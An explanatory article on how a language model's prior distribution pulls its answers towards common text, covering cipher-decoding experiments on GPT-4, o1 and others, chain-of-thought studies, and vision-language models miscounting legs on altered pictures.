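# How the prior distribution of a large language model influences its answers, and how that influence is found and corrected

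## What a language model's prior is and how it reaches an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, chooses one, and repeats the process. It learned those probabilities from a very large amount of text, so some outputs are more probable than others even before anyone asks it a particular question. Researchers call these initial probabilities the model's prior distribution, or prior. The prior is useful most of the time, but it can also lead a model to write a common answer when the question calls for a rare one.

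Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*. They asked Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), to decode "jogjefm" one letter at a time. The cipher moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, and the prompt first showed how "appmphz" decodes to "zoology". The model got all seven letters right (i, n, f, i, d, e, l), but on the last line, where it only had to join them into "infidel", it wrote "infield".

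The two words are anagrams and share their first four letters, so a tired person might make the same mistake. But the cipher rules out "infield", which would have been encoded as "jogjfme", and the model had just written the correct letters in the correct order. It could still give the wrong word because of how such a model picks its words.

### How the model picks each piece of text

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before the network processes it. "Infidel" starts with the token "inf". Llama 3's whole error came from writing the more likely token "in" instead of "inf", which it then followed with "field".

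For each such choice the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter. A lead of 2.3 makes one token about ten times as probable as another. The exponential of a number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be. The program then takes the top token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a longer string is the product of these steps, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The model cannot go back and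 change a token it has already written.

The logits come out at the end of a stack of layers. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists the dimensions of Llama 3 8B: 32 layers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and an internal vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. That vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, and Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

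h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits. With a method called the logit lens, researchers can apply the same conversion to the vector from a middle layer to see what the model would predict at that depth.

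Lombardo and colleagues used a trained refinement of the lens on eight models from two families. In the earliest layers, the token the model would finally choose was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions. This rose to 35% by the end of the first phase, roughly a fifth of the way through the network. The next three fifths of the network mostly narrowed down the existing set of candidates. The study did not cover ciphers, but given these results it is plausible that "in" and "inf" were competing candidates through much of the network.

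The preferences come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in a vast number of passages. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the word that really came next would get a higher probability next time (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*). After "I wrote a", a trained model should give "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text (Llama Team, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

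Simple statistics of that text describe much of a language model's behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed language models of three designs through training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour: how frequent a word is, how probable it is after the few words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Only frequency is a prior in the strict sense, because the other two depend on the preceding text.

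In the second stage, post-training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3's developers trained it on example instructions with good answers, and then on human preferences between competing answers. This stage also shapes the model's preferences, so a chat model's prior reflects more than the frequencies in its pretraining text. The distribution can also be very narrow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), an instruction-tuned model was told to draw answers at random from a stated distribution. For every target that called for variety, it gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless based their account on pretraining alone, because they conjectured that it matters more, as it makes up far more of the training.

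### Why the prior matters when only one answer is right

The standard explanation of the "infield" error comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They describe the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, and rewrite that probability with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of an answer given the input. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. For example, it is the probability that the coded message would read "jogjefm" if the hidden word were "infield". P(output) is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the message. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Computing the right side for every candidate and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities that add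 up to one.

For many requests, several outputs fit the input, and the more common ones are favored, as expected. With a cipher, only one output fits. The likelihood of "jogjefm" is 1 if the word is "infidel" and 0 if it is anything else. Zero times any prior is zero, so "infield" would be ruled out even if it were a million times as common.

That holds for a perfect decoder, but a neural network only estimates how well an answer fits, and its estimates are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Wrong candidates therefore get a little probability, which the prior then multiplies.

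The prior can outweigh the decoding. Suppose, for illustration, that "infield" is ten times as common as "infidel", that these are the only two candidates, and that the model's decoding favours "infidel", the right answer, by 0.8 to 0.2. "Infidel" scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and "infield" scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, so "infidel" gets a probability of 0.8 / 2.8, or 29%. If the decoding favours "infidel" by 0.99 to 0.01, the scores are 0.99 and 0.1, and "infidel" gets 91%.

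| Fit of "infidel" against "infield" (invented) | Final probability of "infidel" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 to 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.91 to 0.09 | 50% |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 91% |
| 1 to 0 | 100% |

The prior is the same in every row, but its influence changes with the model's uncertainty. In logits, the more common word starts with a lead of 2.3, so the evidence must favor the other word by more than that to overcome it. If the program always takes the most probable answer, the outcome changes abruptly. With these numbers, it would be wrong every time at 0.8 and right every time at 0.99.

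Real errors follow a similar gradient. McCoy and colleagues encoded sentences after replacing one word with an improbable one, as in "their names were chanted for security reasons". OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter. On such sentences, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of ten places, which people rarely use. It decoded one sentence with that shift, about a doctor of humanities who had founded a newspaper, as "To be or not to be, that is the question". When the decoding gives the model almost no information, it is in effect drawing from its prior, in which famous quotations are very probable.

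The rarity of the shift matters because a model that has seen few examples of a task in training will estimate poorly which answers fit. The prior should therefore influence its answers more on rare tasks, even when they are no harder in principle.

Tokenization may well be part of the reason the estimates of fit are poor, but it does not explain why the errors lean towards common words. The models read tokens and never see letters, so these tasks might be unfair to them. McCoy and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. They grant that the spelling may still be harder for the models to access than if the input listed every letter.

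McCoy and colleagues use the Bayesian account to describe the problem a language model has to solve. They argue that a system that solves it reasonably well should behave as if it weighed a prior and a likelihood, but they do not claim that the model actually computes the two and multiplies them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place this account at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem and its ideal solution and leaves the mechanism open. They add that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the model show where something else needs explaining.

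Language models do not always follow Bayes' rule, so it is better treated as a benchmark than as a description of how they reach answers. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference between two answers survives when new evidence arrives. This prior weight is 1 for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but it was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the models they tested on arithmetic questions.

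The argument is also loose, because nobody observes the model's estimate of fit directly, and one could explain almost any single error after the fact, including "infield", by assuming enough noise in that estimate. Stronger support comes from the account's prediction that accuracy should drop as the right answer gets rarer, even on tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. That prediction could have been wrong, but accuracy does drop, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern even in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Rare answers are harder for these models but not impossible, and better prompting can raise accuracy a good deal.

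### Four things a prior can favour

The phrase "before it takes the input into account" is vague because a prompt has many parts. In the cipher example, the prior is what the model would guess after reading the instructions and the worked example but not the coded word. In other tasks, a different part of the prompt should decide the answer, and the prior favours a different kind of answer.

| What the prior favours | Illustration | What should have decided |
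|---|---|---|
| Common strings | "infield" for "infidel" | The coded letters |
| Answer labels | "Positive" for a lukewarm review, or option A whatever A contains | The item to be judged |
| Known facts | "Paris", when a supplied text makes London the capital of France | The supplied text |
| Familiar solutions | The usual answer to a famous riddle after someone has altered a detail | The altered detail |

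These differences affect how the answers can be corrected. A preference for the label "positive" may stay much the same from one review to the next, so a single adjustment could work for a whole test. A preference for "Paris" exists only for questions about France, so finding it requires asking the model the question without the document, and doing the same for each other country.

For known facts, "prior" also has a slightly different meaning. Kawada and Kellis use it for the model's distribution over answers after it has read the question but before it receives any outside evidence. In their example, the model must compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a faulty calculator reports 137. If the model was already inclined to answer 137, the report reinforces that mistake. Otherwise, the model is more likely to resist it.

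The categories overlap. "Paris" is a common word and also part of a well-known fact, and the usual answer to a famous riddle is also a string that the training text repeats many times. An experiment on one of these preferences has to hold the others constant, or researchers may attribute the effect to the wrong one.

### When the prior helps, and how its pull differs from ignorance

The same arithmetic that produces "infield" often produces the right answer. When a typing error in a message matches no real word exactly, a preference for real and common words will usually recover the intended one. A model that deferred to every source would also repeat their mistakes, and a preference for known facts gives some protection when a document or a calculator is wrong.

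In the worked example, choosing "infield" at 0.8 to 0.2 is the better bet if "infield" really does appear ten times as often among coded messages. Someone who decoded many such messages with that much uncertainty would get more of them right by using the prior than by ignoring it. The mistake is being uncertain about an answer that the letters determine. A second mistake is applying a prior from one setting to another where it does not hold. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to count sequences of letters whose lengths they had spread evenly from 1 to 100. Ordinary text mentions 30 far more often than 29, but the two lengths were equally likely in that test, so a preference for round numbers did not help.

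Zhang and colleagues call tasks like these prior-dominated, meaning that the prior tends to lead to wrong answers. A task can be hard without being prior-dominated. Their example is multiplying two three-digit numbers, which is hard for the model, but almost all the possible answers are so rare in text that the prior doesn't favor any of them by much.

A wrong answer caused by a prior also differs from one caused by missing knowledge, although the two can look identical. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found a practical way to tell ignorance from errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it answered correctly all six times and as ignorant if it never did, and they set aside the questions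 in between. Then they changed the prompt and asked the known questions again.

The models now got 4% to 24% of the known answers wrong, depending on the model, the set of questions and the prompt. Error rates were highest with prompts that contained false answers to other questions, but even a plain request for factual and precise answers caused some errors. Given that request, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox.

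Simhi and colleagues also tested a remedy, an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had learned, but never more than about 3% of the errors on questions whose answers it hadn't. An instruction contains no facts about Greenland, so it can only help a model that already has them. Ku and colleagues connect this kind of gap, between the facts a model has and the answers it gives, to an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion.

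A misleading prompt can also make a model answer wrongly when it knows the right answer, so not every such error comes from the prior. Nothing in the Arctic fox case shows that the fox was the more common answer. Attributing an error to the prior requires evidence that the wrong answers are more probable as text than the right ones, and that the same model succeeds on equivalent problems whose answers are common. Llama 3's counting fits that description, with high accuracy at round numbers and zero accuracy at most others. Its accuracy also rose when Zhang and colleagues merely told it not to rely on its prior knowledge, which suggests that it could have produced at least some of the answers it missed.

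## How the probability of the right answer affects accuracy

The evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change how common the correct answer is. This work began in 2023 with *Embers of Autoregression*, in which McCoy and colleagues gave eleven tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The title refers to the training task of predicting each word from the words before it.

In six of the tasks, the model rearranges or recodes text: it reverses the order of a list of words, swaps each article ("a", "an" or "the") with the word before it, joins the first letters of several words into an acronym, decodes a shift cipher, translates into or out of Pig Latin (a children's code that turns "frogs" into "ogsfray"), or replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard. In two more, it counts the items in a list or sorts them. Two are arithmetic: multiplying three-digit numbers,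 and multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32. In the last, the model gives a public figure's date of birth.

Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. A person who can decode one message by moving each letter back thirteen places can decode another, whether or not it makes sense. If a model followed such a procedure, the probability of the answer would not affect its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks unusual enough for the models to make mistakes, since a model that is always right or always wrong cannot do better on common answers than on rare ones.

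### Sentences that differ mainly in probability

For the high-probability set, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, in which GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, gave no word a very low probability. For the medium set, they used RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, to replace some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and kept the sentence grammatical. For the low set, they shuffled the medium sentences, leaving the first and last words in place. One sentence went from "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" to "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then to "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

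The table shows the averages for messages in rot-13, the cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places. The log probabilities come from GPT-2, a stand-in for the tested models. A lower (more negative) value means less probable text.

| Set | Letters and other characters | Tokens in the answer | Log probability of the coded message | Log probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98.7 | 19.7 | −302.6 | −58.4 |
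| Medium | 98.7 | 19.7 | −304.5 | −86.3 |
| Low | 98.7 | 19.7 | −306.9 | −144.5 |

The answers are equally long in all three sets, and the coded messages are about equally improbable, so only the probability of the answer changes much. Length matters because a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Tokenization is unlikely to explain a gap between the sets, because both models did well on the spelling test.

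### Common answers, common tasks and common inputs

Three kinds of commonness could affect accuracy, and McCoy and colleagues varied them separately. Output probability concerns the correct answer. Task frequency is how often the task itself appears in text, for example one cipher compared with another. Input probability concerns the text that the model receives. These are the results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4:

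| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| | Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| | Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |
| Task frequency | Encoding in a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
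| | Sorting words in alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| | Computing (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Input probability | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| | Birthdays of often or seldom mentioned people | 99% | 23% |

Output probability had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in every task where McCoy and colleagues varied it, although GPT-4's drop on acronyms was small. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy followed how often the number appears in web text (a rank correlation of 0.84) more closely than the number's size (0.70). To control for size, McCoy and colleagues compared twelve common numbers with their four nearest neighbours, for example 30 with 28, 29, 31 and 32, which also average 30. The models were much more accurate on the common numbers.

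Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Counting two places is no harder than counting three, but people rarely use a shift of two. The most common shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text, are one, three and thirteen. The Pig Latin variants are even more alike. They differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" becomes "andway" in one and "andhay" in another.

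GPT-4 was far better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, and C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. Ascending and descending numerical order are much closer in frequency, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. The difficulty of reverse alphabetical sorting therefore did not come from working backwards.

Task frequency is not itself a preference for certain answers, but it affects how much room the prior has to act.

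Input probability had the weakest effect. GPT-4 was significantly less accurate on low-probability inputs when encoding text in rot-13, but McCoy and colleagues found no significant effect when it reversed words, encoded Pig Latin or formed acronyms. Birthdays are the exception because nobody can work out a date of birth from a name, so the model's training data must have included that person.

The Bayesian account explains why the probability of the output affects accuracy more than the probability of the input. When the model compares candidate answers to an input, the probability of that input is the same for all of them and cancels out, but the probability of each answer counts directly. A rare input can reduce accuracy only indirectly, by making the model worse at judging which answers fit. This should happen mainly when the task depends on having seen that particular input before, because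 neural networks can usually apply what they have learned to new inputs. A rare output can cause the same difficulty, and the prior also counts against it whenever the model is at all uncertain.

Rot-13 can test whether improbable inputs or improbable outputs reduce accuracy more. It shifts each letter thirteen places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Decoding turns gibberish into English, and encoding does the reverse. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but encoded only 21% of them, which suggests that improbable outputs are the bigger problem. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the output was a normal sentence and 86% when the input was.

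McCoy and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0 for the 2024 journal version of their study. Output probability had a significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers and Claude 3 on acronyms. Gemini 1.0 got every cipher wrong, so its accuracy couldn't vary with probability, and Claude 3 formed rare and common acronyms about equally well. Claude 3 could also decode some ciphers with rare shifts, but its accuracy was still much higher at a shift of thirteen.

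### Whether rare strings are simply harder

Output probability affects accuracy even after accounting for some other reasons that rare strings might be harder to produce. The strings were matched for length, and in regressions by McCoy and colleagues that accounted for length and input probability, output probability still had a clear effect on rot-13 decoding (p < 0.0001). Unfamiliar words cannot be the whole explanation either, because the medium- and low-probability sets contain the same words in a different order, and accuracy still rose with the probability of the sentence.

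The article-swapping task needed a separate check because its input and output contain the same words, so their probabilities rise and fall together. McCoy and colleagues tested four versions. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% on the two versions where the correct output was a normal sentence, and 57% and 5% on the two where the input was normal and the output was scrambled.

These controls do not rule out a stronger form of the objection. A model is trained on very little text that resembles a shuffled sentence, so it may also be worse at estimating how well such a sentence fits the coded message. Accuracy would then fall even if the model had no bias towards common answers.

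The errors help to decide between these explanations. If improbable answers were only harder, the mistakes should not favour common words. But GPT-4's mistakes tended to be common words that looked similar to the right ones, as when it turned "chanted" into "changed".

Not all the mistakes fit this pattern. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, when the shift was two. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers, and treat it as a different problem from a preference for common text. But "decryption" is a likely word after a prompt about codes, so this is still an effect of the prior.

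### When the model writes out its steps

In these experiments the models answered without first writing out intermediate steps. Prompting a model to write out those steps, a method called chain of thought, often improves accuracy. For a cipher, the model decodes one letter per line and then joins the letters, so researchers can also see whether an error arose in decoding or in joining.

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested how well GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decoded shift ciphers at all 25 possible shifts. They made seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so every answer was two tokens long. They ranked the strings by their probability under GPT-2 and divided them into five groups. The most probable group had words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least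 probable had nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

Without written steps, GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%. Prabhakar and colleagues found signs of three processes behind that figure:

- **Noisy reasoning.** Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy to undo by moving one place in the other direction, so the number of places to count is the smaller of n and 26 − n. Each extra place seems to add some chance of a slip. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 also sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction.
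- **Memorization.** A shift of 13 requires the most counting, yet accuracy jumped there. Online forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so the models have probably seen many examples.
- **Probability.** Accuracy was much higher for common words than for nonsense. Varying the probability of the answer moved GPT-4's accuracy between 26% and 70%.

A regression confirmed that all three factors mattered for GPT-4. The model scored almost perfectly when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, so it could do the underlying calculation. The number version doesn't require knowledge of the alphabet, and it has no familiar word that GPT-4 might give instead of the correct answer.

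The written steps also bear on the objection that rare strings are simply harder. Prabhakar and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4's letters were all correct and how often its final word was. Adding up their counts for 100 words in each condition gives this comparison:

| Shift and type of answer | All letters correct in the steps | Final word correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, probable word | 26 | 53 |
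| Shift of 4, improbable string | 21 | 8 |
| Shift of 13, probable word | 16 | 70 |
| Shift of 13, improbable string | 16 | 26 |

Almost the entire gap in accuracy between words and nonsense appeared when GPT-4 joined the decoded letters into an answer. It decoded the letters themselves about equally well in both cases, which suggests that nonsense was not simply harder to decode. With a shift of 13, it gave the right answer after decoding letters incorrectly 55 times for probable words and 19 times for improbable strings. With a shift of 4, it decoded every letter correctly for 21 improbable strings but then wrote something else for 14 of them, the same kind of mistake as writing "infield" for "infidel".

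This comparison covers one model and two shifts. Across all the shifts, Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its joined letters, especially for improbable strings. The large gains from changing the letters for common words at shifts of 4 and 13 are therefore not typical.

It is less certain why GPT-4 could recover from wrong letters more often at a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had memorized parts of that cipher and could therefore also get the answer directly from the coded word.

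The steps help only if the model writes out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to roughly what it was without any steps. Many of the model's answers were words such as "encryption" and "Instagram", as we would expect if it had fallen back on its prior.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

Reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought without a special prompt, but at least one still shows the effect. In October 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on some of the earlier tasks. It did much better than the older models, particularly at swapping articles, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports its length. In all four tasks where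 the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

There are two possible causes. The model may drift towards probable text while it writes its chain of thought, as GPT-4 did. Or it may compare several lines of reasoning and favour one that ends in a plausible-looking answer. Outside researchers cannot tell whether either is happening because the chain of thought is hidden.

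Task frequency still affected o1's accuracy on harder tests, although o1 at first scored about the same on common and rare versions of the same task. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the first tests were too easy for o1, so they made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". o1 was then clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. A gap also reappeared when they combined a rare cipher with improbable answers. In the acronym task, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

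*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a large effect in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training. In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested the model on texts made of real words and texts made of nonsense words, and it wrote out the letter mappings before answering.

| GPT-4o, decoding | Real words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 | 100% | 28% |
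| Shift of 6 | 80% | 40% |
| Shift of 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorized the coded forms of some real words. This is plausible for a shift of 3, where, without writing any steps, it could also encode 64% of the real texts but only 4% of the nonsense. But at shifts of 6 and 9 it could encode almost none of either. It had probably memorized few pairs for those shifts, so a preference for real words as output better explains the remaining gap. Nonsense also tends to break into more tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

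The highest scores are in *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on all 25 shifts. With a simple instruction to work step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words and GPT-4o decoded 79.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, reached 98.4% at its highest effort setting. Chen and colleagues took their words only from the most probable of Prabhakar and colleagues' five groups, so the result shows that o3-mini can decode any shift when the answer is a common string, but not how well it would decode an improbable string such as "xcbrouw".

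Low scores, too, can have causes unrelated to the prior. At the same setting, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 24.6% with a different prompt that required choosing a strategy first. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to badly formatted answers.

### What a perfect score can show

Today's models are much stronger than any of these, so the old accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often current models fail at simple ciphers. Near-perfect accuracy on such a task would be enough for someone who only wants the message decoded, and it would mean that the evidence outweighs the prior on those problems.

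A model's prior can still affect its probabilities even when its accuracy is the same for common and rare answers. For example, if a common wrong answer starts with a lead of 2.3 logits and the model's decoding favours the right answer by 10 logits, the right answer wins by 7.7 logits and gets a probability of 99.95%. If the right answer were the common one, it would win by 12.3 logits and get more than 99.999%. With the same prior, a program that always takes the most probable answer would score 100% in both cases.

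A gap in accuracy can therefore appear only when the evidence is weak enough for the prior to change some answers. Harder problems can create that condition, as they did for o1. The number of tokens a model uses can also show a difference when accuracy does not. Another option is to remove the evidence completely. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a version of the cipher task in which the model has to name the shift, but the coded text gives no meaningful reason to prefer one shift over another. The model's choices then reflect its prior, however good it is at decoding.

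## How familiar pictures and puzzles override altered details

In the cipher experiments, the right answer was an unusual piece of text. A prior can also lead a model away from an ordinary answer, such as the number five. Suppose someone shows a model a picture of a five-legged dog and asks how many legs it has. Nearly every dog in the training data had four, so a model that recognizes a dog can answer "four" without counting.

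Researchers use counterfactual tests to measure how often this happens. They check that the model answers correctly about the original picture or puzzle, change one detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and calculate the bias rate, which is the share of cases where the model still gives the usual answer. Unlike accuracy, the bias rate can help distinguish a model that follows its prior from one that counts badly. If the usual answer is "four", a model that counts badly should sometimes answer "three" or "six", while a model that follows its prior will keep answering "four".

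### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, called VLMBias, on five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter logos, for example by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They wrote code to make the pictures of flags, boards and other regular shapes. People checked the pictures and threw out the unclear ones. The test has 1,392 pictures, counting each of a picture's three sizes separately.

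All five models scored 100% on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what would be correct for the familiar version.

| Subject | What changed | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or similar parts | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
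| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Answer reversed in half the pictures | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The averages understate the problem because they include the illusions and the grids. The illusions came with yes-or-no questions, and half of the pictures were originals, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 50%. On the altered illusions alone, accuracy was 24%. The grids have no textbook answer because Vo and colleagues invented them, so the "usual" answer is the one that the neighbouring cells suggest. Over the other five subjects, accuracy averages 9.2% and the bias rate averages 87.5%.

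Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the normal number of legs for every altered animal. Showing the models the original and altered animals side by side didn't help much. When asked whether both had the same number of legs, they correctly answered no only 12% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Ambiguous wording doesn't explain these results. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about the species, but "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to misread. Accuracy across all seven subjects was still only 17.7% with the second kind of wording, compared with 16.5% with the first. A third question, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", is a weaker test because an animal with five legs does have four.

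Removing the background made the largest difference, raising accuracy by 21 points to 38% and lowering the bias rate by 41 points to 35%. About half of the answers that stopped matching the usual count were therefore still wrong. The background evidently helps to trigger the usual answer, but these models still count poorly without it.

Instructions did much less. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge added 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check added 2.7.

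On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The models set their own reasoning length, so accuracy may have fallen only because they reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. In 36% of cases, o3 did not reason at all before answering.

### Whether the models can see the change

Tripling the width and height of the pictures raised the models' average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. This suggests that low resolution caused few of their errors, even though some of the altered details were small, such as a bird's thin extra leg or the badge on a car.

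The pictures are also clear to people. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 participants, and those who had two seconds to look counted the legs of altered animals correctly 94% of the time. Those who had a fifth of a second were right half the time and gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time. When hurried, people seem to rely on what they already know about the animal, as the models do.

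Tests of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, provide more direct evidence. Like other vision-language models, it has an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors, which the language model then processes. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, which is chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The encoder had therefore captured the difference, but the complete model did not use it.

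However, the classifier was trained on thousands of examples of this one distinction, and it may have picked up traces of the image editing as well as the legs. The complete model was also only 66% correct at telling four plain rectangles from five, although there is no usual number of rectangles to expect. Weak counting therefore explains part of the model's trouble with legs, and a familiar animal makes that trouble worse.

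o4-mini shows the same mixture. Vo and colleagues gave it labelled examples of normal and five-legged animals, and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. It had mostly stopped giving the usual answer but still usually miscounted the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. Moondream, a far smaller model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right without a hint.

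Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tried to remove counting difficulty from the comparison by using 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, mostly with small numbers and conspicuous changes, such as a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads. Sixteen models chose among four options, averaging 91.6% correct on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. For the altered pictures, 39.1% of answers gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so 77% of the errors matched the prior. If the models had only miscounted, their errors would have been spread more evenly across the wrong options.

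People scored 98.9% and 97.5% on the same pictures. These are majority-vote scores from 25 people per picture, so individuals would probably have scored somewhat lower, but not nearly low enough to close the gap.

Removing a part misled the models more often than adding one. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part missing and 22% to 36% of those with a part added. An added tail is visible evidence against the usual answer, while a missing leg leaves only a gap as evidence.

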